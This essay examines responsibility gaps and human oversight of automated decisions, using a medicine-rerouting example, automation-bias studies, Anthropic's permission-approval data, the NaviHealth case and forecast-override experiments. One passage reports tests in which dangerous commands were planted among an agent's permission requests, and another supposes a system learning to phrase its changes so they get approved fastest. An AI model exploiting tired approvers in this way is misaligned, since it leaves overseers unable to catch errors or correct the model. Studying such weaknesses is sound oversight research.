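Australia's law avoids much of the difficulty by judging each party's conduct instead of its share of the outcome. The prosecution has to prove that a scheduler failed to take a reasonably practicable step. It does not have to prove what share of an accident the scheduler caused, or even that an accident happened. This also helps with precautions. If hiring a second approver is reasonably practicable and the law covers the risk, a company has the same duty to hire one whether it would bear all of a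 loss or a quarter of it.

Even if the law gives everyone in the chain a duty, an investigator still has to find out what each person did. De Paoli Transport had 32 vehicles, and two people scheduled the trips. The investigator's job would be much harder if a distributor, a carrier and a foreign vendor each held part of the evidence and had reasons to blame one another. Unless the investigator has the time and power to look beyond the log, the law may in practice punish only the people named in it.

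In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson suggested making particular people responsible for finding and correcting faults in how an organisation works. The distribution company could ask one manager to trace the depot data every few months, from the cold-store door to the approval screen. If the manager discovered that nobody was checking the age of the records and then did nothing, that would be more than a small failure on the manager's part.

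### The responsibility gap

Responsibility is hard to trace when many people contribute to an outcome. The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that in some cases nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues that we hold people responsible for what a machine does because they control it, meaning they can know how it will behave and decide whether to use it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its behaviour in ways that its makers did not program and that neither they nor the operator can predict. If responsibility requires this control, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

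The original rerouting example does not fit his argument. The system applied a fixed rule to a stale record, and anyone who knew how often the company updated its records could have predicted the result. But suppose the system retrains itself every week on completed deliveries. Some depots often report cold-store faults that turn out to be false alarms, so the system gradually learns to ignore such reports. This time the depot worker reports the fault within minutes and the record is correct, but the system still sends the medicines to that depot. The approval screen shows a green tick. Nobody wrote a rule to ignore fault reports or knew that the system had learned to do so.

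Someone can still be responsible even if nobody could have predicted this particular error. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but they can foresee that it might bite one. Similarly, the vendor and the company needed to know that a system that keeps changing can learn something dangerous, and to limit what it could do with medicines. They could have kept the cold-store rule outside the part that learns, or tested each week's version on simulated faults before using it.

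Some philosophers go further and deny that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. On a view like his, people can demand an explanation or insist on changes without first finding one person who had full control. The hospital could ask the company why it let a self-training system route medicines. The company might or might not have a good reason, but it could not claim that no one was answerable for the decision.

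In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and to explain why we should worry about them if they do. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. If lightning destroys a well-maintained cold store full of medicines, there may be no one to blame, and few would see this as a problem for our idea of responsibility. Defenders of the gap need to explain why an AI system's unforeseeable error is worse.

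One possible answer is that harm from an AI system differs from harm from lightning because companies choose to use the system and profit from it. But that is a reason to hold the companies responsible, so it weakens the case for a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument is strongest when the vendor and the company took every reasonable precaution and the system still did something new. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Vicarious liability would not help the owner of the medicines either, though the company might still owe the owner their value under its contract. The company should also explain what happened and make sure it does not happen again.

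### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a way to prevent responsibility gaps through design. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They argue that control depends on how the people, software and organisation work together, and that having a person involved in the decision is not enough. Control must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

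*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts. In the rerouting example, the most important reason is to keep the medicines usable for the hospital, and the crucial fact is whether the cold store works. One way to test tracking is to change the fact and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the company updates its depot records at six every morning and the cold store fails at seven. For the next 23 hours, every run will use a record that lists the cold store as working, because the system responds to the record and not to the cold store itself.

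Even with fresh records, the system would fail to track what matters about the load if it treated an hour's delay to medicines as no worse than an hour's delay to printer paper. But the condition applies to the people as well, so the software does not have to do all the tracking. If drivers always checked the cold store before unloading and had the authority to take chilled goods elsewhere, the whole arrangement could respond to a breakdown that the software had missed.

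*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand two things: first, what the system can do and how it might affect the world, and second, that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The duty manager knows that the company will ask about the approvals but may not know that the records can be a day old. An engineer at the vendor may understand exactly how the software handles old records without ever thinking about a hospital. Each would then meet only one of the two conditions. The operations director could meet both by learning how the data reach the system and agreeing to answer for it.

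The two conditions leave open whose reasons the system should track when the company's wish to save fuel, the driver's need for rest and the hospital's need for medicines conflict. Tracing can also be too easy to satisfy on paper. A company could send the duty manager on a course about the software and then claim that someone understood it, without changing the two-hour limit or the screen. The Australian principle of matching duties to each party's capacity to control or influence the risk is a useful addition, because understanding a danger is not enough if a person lacks the power to prevent it.

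The conditions also suggest how to handle the self-training system. Before each new version went live, someone would have to test whether a reported fault still kept chilled goods away from a depot, and someone with the authority to reject the version would have to see the result. One person could fill both roles, or two people at different companies could. If neither the vendor nor the distributor can find anyone able to do this, they should not let the system route medicines.

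## Whether approvers catch wrong recommendations

Testing a new version of the routing software helps only if the person who sees the result can recognise a bad one. The duty manager's approval also depends on recognising bad changes, and the four views differ over this weakness. A signature implies that the signer looked at the change and would have refused it if something had been wrong. If duty managers miss most bad changes however hard they try, their signatures can't imply that, and there is much less to hold them responsible for under the second view.

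The planner's best defence, that someone else would check each change, is also weak if planners know that the check rarely works. The third view is strengthened the most, since only the company can measure how many errors its approvers miss.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The duty manager would make one by approving the medicines' new depot after a colleague had mentioned that its cold store was down. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system gave no warning. The manager would make one if they saw that the depot's record was fourteen hours old but did not question it, since no alert had appeared.

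Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this subject in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. People monitor a machine least well when other tasks compete for their attention. After a night of wrong approvals, a memo telling duty managers to be more careful will therefore probably do little.

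Several conditions make the problem worse, and the rerouting example has most of them. Time pressure rules out slower checks, such as a four-minute phone call. People pay less attention as they work through a long list. When errors are rare, people learn to see checking as a waste of time. If five of the 240 changes are wrong, a manager who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. The manager may never hear about most of the mistakes, because a badly routed load of printer paper only arrives late.

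Loss of practice causes harm more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. A duty manager who spent ten years routing lorries by hand may remember that one depot's cold store tends to fail in bad weather, but a manager who has only ever approved the software's routes has had less chance to learn this.

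The legal and policy scholar Ben Green applied such findings to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

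Approvers who catch a few errors are better than no check, provided the company doesn't give up a stronger check because of them. But a company that trusts its approvers may decide not to pay for hourly depot records, which are a stronger check.

### The arithmetic of a thirty-second check

Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 240 changes are wrong and that a thirty-second check catches 20% of wrong changes. On average, the duty manager catches one of the five and approves four. If one of the five is the change for the medicines, they have an 80% chance of going to the broken cold store. If the checks are independent, the manager has about a one in three chance of catching none of the five.

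A duty manager who spent three minutes on each change would need 12 hours, and the lorries leave in two. Six duty managers could check all the changes in time, but the company has one on shift.

The manager will also reject some good changes. If the quick check wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, the manager turns down about twelve of them for the one bad change caught. Each wrong rejection leaves a load routed through the closed motorway until someone replans it. A manager who hears complaints only about the wrong rejections will probably start rejecting fewer changes.

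The 20% is an average over very different errors. Anyone who knows the roads can see within seconds that a lorry can't cover 300 miles in two hours, but looking at a green tick for three minutes instead of thirty seconds won't reveal that a cold store is broken. Extra time helps only if the manager can use it to find out something new, for example by opening the depot's record or ringing the depot. Showing the age of each record on the screen might therefore help managers catch more errors than doubling their time would.

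### How often people approve an agent's requests

Approval rates in practice are very high, at least in software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of the permission requests it shows them during a task.

That figure alone doesn't prove that people are approving carelessly. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A perfectly attentive duty manager in the example above would also approve 98% of the changes. To learn whether people notice bad requests, someone has to insert one deliberately and see whether they approve it.

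Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command.

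Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with automated checks, so it stood to benefit if human approvers did badly. The testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and might have been more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and people presumably miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones.

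The fall in attention during a session matters most for a long list. Suppose the duty manager catches 17% of errors in the first 50 lines and 5% in the other 190. With five errors spread evenly through the list, the manager would catch 0.4 of them on average, and would be more than three times as likely to catch the error affecting the medicines if it were on line 10 than if it were on line 200. The company could put chilled goods at the top of the list at almost no cost.

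Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes for whole pieces of work, a much higher rate than for small decisions. The comparison is loose, since a user may reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted. Still, it suggests people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

The rerouting company could apply this by grouping the changes by destination. If the 240 changes involve eight depots, the duty manager would have eight decisions to make and fifteen minutes for each, long enough to ring the depot.

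Frequent permission requests also encourage people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Duty managers with an "approve all" button would be similarly tempted on a busy night, though the log would still show 240 approvals.

### Calling the system an employee

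How a company describes its AI to staff may also affect how well they check it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), quotes a senior executive at a logistics company who said its AI agent was "treated as a team member", with a job description and performance targets like an employee's. The paper comes from Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm.

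The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation charts or on charts of who does which work. They invited all the managers to an experiment about a week later, and 813 remained after they excluded people who failed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human-resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. Everyone in the same field got identical documents, but the researchers randomly varied what the managers read about who had drafted them. A third of the managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

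Across all 813 managers, labelling the drafts as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their org charts. In that group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts scored about 16% lower on finding errors than those who thought an AI tool had.

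Wiles and colleagues scored managers using F1, which combines *recall*, the share of the real errors that a manager found, with *precision*, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a document has ten errors and a manager flags six things, four of them correctly, the manager has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.5. In the affected group, the average F1 fell by about 7 points from 0.44. Recall also fell by about 7 points, so the managers missed more errors, and the drop in F1 did not come only from wrong flags.

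These managers also asked for a further review more often. Almost everyone in the study asked for one when it was free, so the researchers paid managers for asking if they had found less than half of the errors and charged them if they had found most of them. Under these terms, half of the managers in the affected group asked for another review when the drafts came from an AI tool. Labeling the AI an employee raised that share by 22 percentage points.

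Wiles and colleagues see a risk that people will use further review as a substitute for checking carefully. The requests for review can also be read more favorably, since managers in this study typically found less than half of the errors and were often right to ask for help. In the affected group, the AI-employee label made requests match actual performance better, so these managers may have known that they had checked badly. A second review still requires another person to be available, and the duty manager has nobody to ask.

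The label also changed whom managers held accountable. Each manager split 100 points of accountability for the documents between themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leadership. In the affected group, the AI-employee label cut the points managers gave themselves by about 9 and raised the AI system's by about 8. One manager interviewed for the paper said that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Describing the drafter as a human employee did not lead to the same poorer checking and additional requests for review.

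The effect of the label is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating with more managers from firms that list AI agents. If 23% of the 813 managers came from such firms, each version of the experiment had only about 60 of them. The difference in accountability between firms that list agents and firms that don't is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The researchers also could not randomly assign firms to list agents, though they found that firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern.

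The more reliable result may be how many errors the reviewers missed overall. Managers in firms that do not list AI agents found an average of 42% of the planted errors when they thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work. They were experienced people checking familiar kinds of document, and every error was visible in the documents they were given. They also had four minutes per document if they reviewed all five, compared with the duty manager's 30 seconds per change.

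### Whether oversight wears people out

People may also get worse at checking recommendations the longer they do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

They argue that an AI agent produces plans, explanations and intermediate steps faster than an overseer can read them, and keeps interrupting to ask for permission. People get tired and take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code must be correct because it passed its tests. Overseers also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill to recognise a bad result.

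Mitchell and colleagues add that the system may then learn from approvals given under these weakened checks. Some developers treat a user's approval as a sign of good performance and train later versions on it. If the rerouting vendor did this, the four bad changes that the duty manager approved would count as successes. The next version might send more chilled goods to the same depot, or present its changes in whatever form gets them approved fastest.

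This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Older research on automation supports its argument well, but some of the newer evidence is thin. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, a task quite different from approving a delivery route.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The Anthropic figures show attention falling within one session, and a tired person can recover by the next morning. Lasting loss of skill is a separate issue and probably depends on whether people still practise the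 work.

Several of the paper's remedies would suit the rerouting company. Duty managers could route some loads by hand each month to keep in practice. On a busy night they could take turns, so that nobody reads 240 lines without a break. For the riskiest loads, the manager could have to choose a depot before seeing the software's choice, because people who see an answer first tend to agree with it. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and according to the paper there is early evidence that users dislike systems which make them rely less on AI, so the company would have to reserve it for a few loads, such as the medicines.

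Better explanations would be of limited help. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people rarely read them closely and that the explanations may be wrong. Even a true explanation could mislead. In the rerouting example, the software could truthfully explain that it chose the nearest depot with a working cold store, which would make the duty manager even more confident in a mistaken choice.

### Targets at NaviHealth

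An approver may notice that a recommendation is wrong and still approve it because the consequences of disagreeing are too serious. The clearest reported case comes from American health insurance. NaviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital, by comparing each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million.

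Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, wrote that a case manager gathered the patient's records, ran the algorithm, and decided whether to press for more care or recommend that the insurer stop paying. One of NaviHealth's doctors then made the final decision, so on paper, two people checked the algorithm's output before it affected the patient.

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. NaviHealth measured stays across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. A case manager who got one patient five extra days would have to cut four days from the other nine.

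Case managers also had little time. One was handling 27 patients, and had recently had 40. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked at NaviHealth, said that case managers did not always dare to request longer stays, and that most requests failed. When a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not yet climb the stairs at his home, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch said that NaviHealth later fired her for missing its performance goals, including the target for length of stay, and for filing documents late.

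UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors made such decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it did not judge employees solely on how closely they followed the algorithm. NaviHealth said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. STAT relied on three former employees, two of them anonymous, for its account of daily practice, but on documents for the existence of the target.

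The target could have weakened the review even if every doctor at NaviHealth judged each case honestly, because the doctor depended on a case manager to assemble the records and speak up for the patient. If a case manager kept quiet to meet the target, the doctor would see a file in which nobody disagreed with the algorithm.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections of its nH Predict algorithm. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that federal law blocked most of their claims but allowed two contract claims to continue, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built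 nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. Over the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers.

The newsletter also explains that the algorithm's widely repeated "90% error rate" is the lawsuit's figure for the share of appealed denials that patients won. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 90% figure is almost no evidence about the other 99.8%.

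Government figures on a related kind of decision are more informative, because more people appealed. In June 2024, 19 companies that run private Medicare plans denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the ones appealed, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026) of a report by the US health department's inspector general. The companies therefore reversed at least 17% of all their denials. The figures cover admissions, not stays cut short, and do not separate decisions that involved an algorithm from those that did not.

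The distribution company could easily introduce a target like NaviHealth's, because rejected changes cause delays and cost money. If it told duty managers to reject no more than 3% of the software's changes, a manager could reject seven of the 240. That would be enough to stop all five bad ones if no more than two of the rejections were false alarms. If the limit were 1%, the manager could reject only two. A manager who found all five errors would then have to knowingly approve three of them or miss the target. The log would record those approvals in the same way as approvals where the manager had missed the error, and blaming the manager for them would overlook the company's responsibility for setting the limit.

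### Whether accountability improves checking

Some evidence supports the second view's claim that accountability makes people check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

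Wiles and colleagues cite *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the wider research by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, for the idea that people put more effort into a judgement when they expect others to evaluate it. But Lerner and Tetlock found that only some kinds of accountability have this effect. Accountability works best when people learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, whose opinion they don't know, and who cares more about how they reached the decision than about how it turned out.

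People at work are often held accountable in ways that don't encourage them to check recommendations. NaviHealth's case managers were judged partly on a number that improved when they agreed with the algorithm. A duty manager who has to justify every late lorry the next morning will learn to approve quickly, while one who has to explain how they divided the two hours has a reason to check the medicines before the printer paper.

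In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the managers who held themselves less accountable also checked less well. This fits the idea that accountability matters, but it doesn't prove that lower accountability caused the worse checking, because the label could have affected each separately. Approvers with no real alternative may also feel little responsibility whatever their employer tells them, as the experiments on blame suggested.

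Even the right kind of accountability may not help much. If it raised the duty manager's catch rate from 20% to 30%, the manager would stop an average of 1.5 of the five bad changes instead of one. The rest would still go through, probably including a cold store that looked fine on the screen.

A company can measure these rates by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether people catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's vendor did something similar with its testers. The distribution company could put ten bad changes into a practice list and have duty managers review it on a quiet afternoon, with the same screen and the same thirty seconds. It should use the results to fix the process and not to rank its staff, because duty managers who expect a ranking will learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

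The results would also affect who can fairly be blamed. If duty managers catch two of the ten and the company keeps the same screen and two-hour limit, it is knowingly accepting that most bad changes will get through. If they catch nine of the ten, including a load of vaccines headed for a depot with no power, a manager who approves the same kind of mistake on a calm night will find it much harder to blame the software.

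## Whether human changes to recommendations improve logistics outcomes

The duty manager has to spot a bad recommendation and also choose a better alternative. Sending the medicines to a second depot doesn't help if that depot is full. Researchers have studied how people change recommendations in warehouses, shops and planning offices, mostly with forecasting and packing software that predates today's AI agents.

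The results affect how much freedom a company should give its approvers. If overrides usually do harm, the company has a commercial reason to discourage them, but it would then be choosing oversight in name only, because nobody would expect its approvers to refuse. If overrides usually help, approvers need the time, information and backing to override recommendations.

Amazon is testing warehouse software that recommends moving workers between areas as the volume of packages changes. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which draws on internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports that some managers asked engineers to switch the system off. They complained that it recommended withdrawing staff after a brief dip in packages, took people from critical areas, and ignored differences in what each worker could do. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm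 dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026" from an Amazon planning document. Amazon replied that it was piloting the tools at a few US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the document came from an early stage of the project.

An algorithm's accuracy is hard to measure when managers override it. If a manager keeps six people in an area where the software recommended four, nobody learns how four would have coped. Another of the documents argued that nobody can meaningfully measure accuracy unless the algorithm is in control. But a company can do this without permanently enforcing every recommendation, by running a trial in which the software decides on some shifts, chosen at random, and managers decide on the others.

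### Packers who switch boxes

Some people depart from a recommendation because they can see something the algorithm can't. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. A conventional optimisation algorithm told them which items to put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and these packages took longer to pack. In about three-quarters of these cases the packer chose a larger box, according to the lecture slides *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023).

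Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from an algorithm's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution. A packer might notice that a padded coat won't fold as flat as its listed dimensions imply. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because nine items fit the box in only one arrangement and a larger box is easier to pack.

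The longer packing times do not prove that every switch was a mistake. A packer who tries the recommended box, finds that the coat won't fit and starts again will take longer than average because the algorithm recommended the wrong box.

Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm, using machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusting the instructions for those packages in advance. From 27 August to 9 September 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or new version in a trial of 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School of Management's summary of the paper. Among the packages that the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

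The trial compared two algorithms, so it didn't test whether Alibaba would have done better by forbidding switches. But it suggests that a company can learn from overrides even when they slow the work. If duty managers keep rejecting routes to one depot, the company should find out what they know about it before telling them to stop.

### Forecasts that planners raise or cut

Human changes to demand forecasts have a mixed record. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts that an AI system made in 2019 for a large European retailer. Each forecast covered one product in one shop on one day, and planners could change it. On average, their changes did not make the forecasts more accurate.

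The average covers both increases and cuts to forecasts. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate, while the cuts were generally more accurate. Kühne Logistics University's *Trust the machine! Enhancing cooperation of AI and human planners* (2022) adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that half of these changes were improvements. Planners tended to overcompensate for the weather or a discount, which the system had already taken into account. When they had information the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%.

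*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were more likely to reduce accuracy, while cuts typically helped, especially large ones. The study found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or gave little information about demand.

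A less accurate forecast can be more profitable. A shop that runs out of batteries loses sales, but if it orders too many, it can sell the extras the next week. So a planner who raises the forecast to avoid empty shelves may help the shop even if the change makes the forecast less accurate.

Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, followed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery company over 69 months. Staff soon came to rely on a new AI system, and forecast errors fell. Errors were larger when people overrode the system. But the system was designed to reduce errors, and with them overproduction, so forecasts shrank over time, and so did sales.

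A forecast that is too low can also appear accurate if the product sells out. If 100 customers want a roll and the bakery makes only 80, it sells 80, and a forecast of 80 appears perfect. An employee who wanted to bake 100 would have been right, but the sales records wouldn't show it. For the same reason, some of the large cuts that planners make may look better than they were, unless researchers correct for products that sold out.

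### Changing a forecast or overruling a decision

Two field experiments measured profit directly and had opposite results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales, but worse on mature and declining ones.

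Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports an experiment at a spare-parts chain with 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For some products, an inventory algorithm used its own demand forecast. For the others, merchants could change the forecast before the algorithm used it, which raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

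The results may differ because merchants in the earlier experiment overruled the tool's decisions about which products to remove from stores, while in the later one they corrected a single input and left the calculation to the algorithm. A merchant who hears that a popular van will soon need new brake pads knows something about demand, but turning that into a stocking decision also requires working out costs and quantities for many stores, which software does well.

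This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither experiment randomly assigned some merchants to change forecasts and others to overrule decisions. If it is right, the rerouting company should let the duty manager mark a cold store as doubtful and rerun the system. The software could then find new destinations for all twelve chilled loads at once, whereas a manager who can only reject individual recommendations has to think of twelve alternatives.

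Kesavan and colleagues also set out when a change makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the amount the merchant adds or takes away. The variance of the error, a measure of how widely errors spread around their average, is then:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The last term measures how closely the merchant's changes move with the algorithm's errors. It is negative when merchants tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), so a merchant who changes forecasts in the right direction can still increase the variance by changing them too much. If the forecast is 120 and true demand is 100, taking off 20 gives a perfect forecast, taking off 40 leaves an error as large as before, and taking off 60 makes the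 error larger.

In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by countering the algorithm's errors, a net reduction of about 1,768.

### New products and valuable products

About two-thirds of the total gain from letting merchants change the forecast came from the 10% of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. For some low-margin products, merchants' changes reduced profit.

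Profit also rose much more for growing products than for established ones. Only 521 of the products were growing, but merchants cut the average squared error of the forecasts for these from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. A growing product has a short or misleading sales history, so an algorithm that learns from past sales has less useful data.

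Kesavan and colleagues attribute the pattern to merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. Merchants have more reason to be careful with high-earning parts and more room to improve on the algorithm with new ones. Gains were also greater for parts from large suppliers, perhaps because merchants are better informed about them.

Both experiments found the same result for growing products, so that result is more convincing than either overall average. For the rerouting company, the equivalent of a growing product might be a depot that opened last month or a road that has never closed before. The duty manager's judgement is probably more useful there than on a route the software has planned many times.

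### Whose interests an override serves

An override may be wrong because the person who made it wanted to please someone. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by the accounting researchers Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole, describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts, but whose average store has room for about 25,000. A predictive model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it.

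In the product category studied, managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations, compared with 5% for the grocery planners. About four in five of the managers' overrides, or 38% of all their decisions, were probably mistakes. In about another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they might have improved.

The model recommended parts for both the retailer's own stores and independently owned stores. Managers were no more likely to override it for one kind than for the other, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores were decisions not to stock a recommended part, compared with only 7% for company stores. According to the managers, independent owners worried more about cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. The researchers concluded that managers were giving in to these owners, often by leaving out parts that would probably have sold.

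Whether that was a bad result depends partly on who pays for unsold stock. An owner who must buy a slow-selling part in advance may reasonably prefer to miss the sale. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, where the owner pays only after a customer buys the part, so that the owner and the retailer want the same thing.

At the distribution company, a depot supervisor might ask the duty manager not to send chilled loads near the end of a shift. If the manager agrees as a favour, the override is for the supervisor's convenience and doesn't show whether the recommendation was wrong. NaviHealth's targets put pressure on case managers to follow their algorithm, while the independent owners influenced the other managers to depart from theirs. Other people's interests affected the decision in both cases, so the number of overrides is weak evidence of how freely people were judging.

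### Knowing when to intervene

People would improve logistics outcomes more if they overrode the algorithm only where it is weak, but the evidence conflicts on whether they do this.

In the car-parts study, managers overrode the model slightly more often when it had less useful data. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand. The researchers found that managers' discretion improved decisions in such cases.

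*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk abstract, describes a field experiment in which store managers delayed orders that a replenishment system recommended, rushed to place orders that it did not, and inflated the quantities. They departed from its recommendations most when these were precise, and complied more when they were poor. The abstract calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers trust themselves when demand is easy to predict but defer to the system when forecasting is hard. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

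More recently, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one (*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*). Planners lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. They were responding to how well the algorithm worked, which does not fit the compliance trap.

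The planners also reacted more strongly to poor performance by an AI system than to identical performance by a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. A duty manager who had seen the rerouting system make one embarrassing mistake might reject many sound route changes the following week. These findings concern the size and direction of the planners' adjustments, so they do not show that the final forecasts were better than the AI's.

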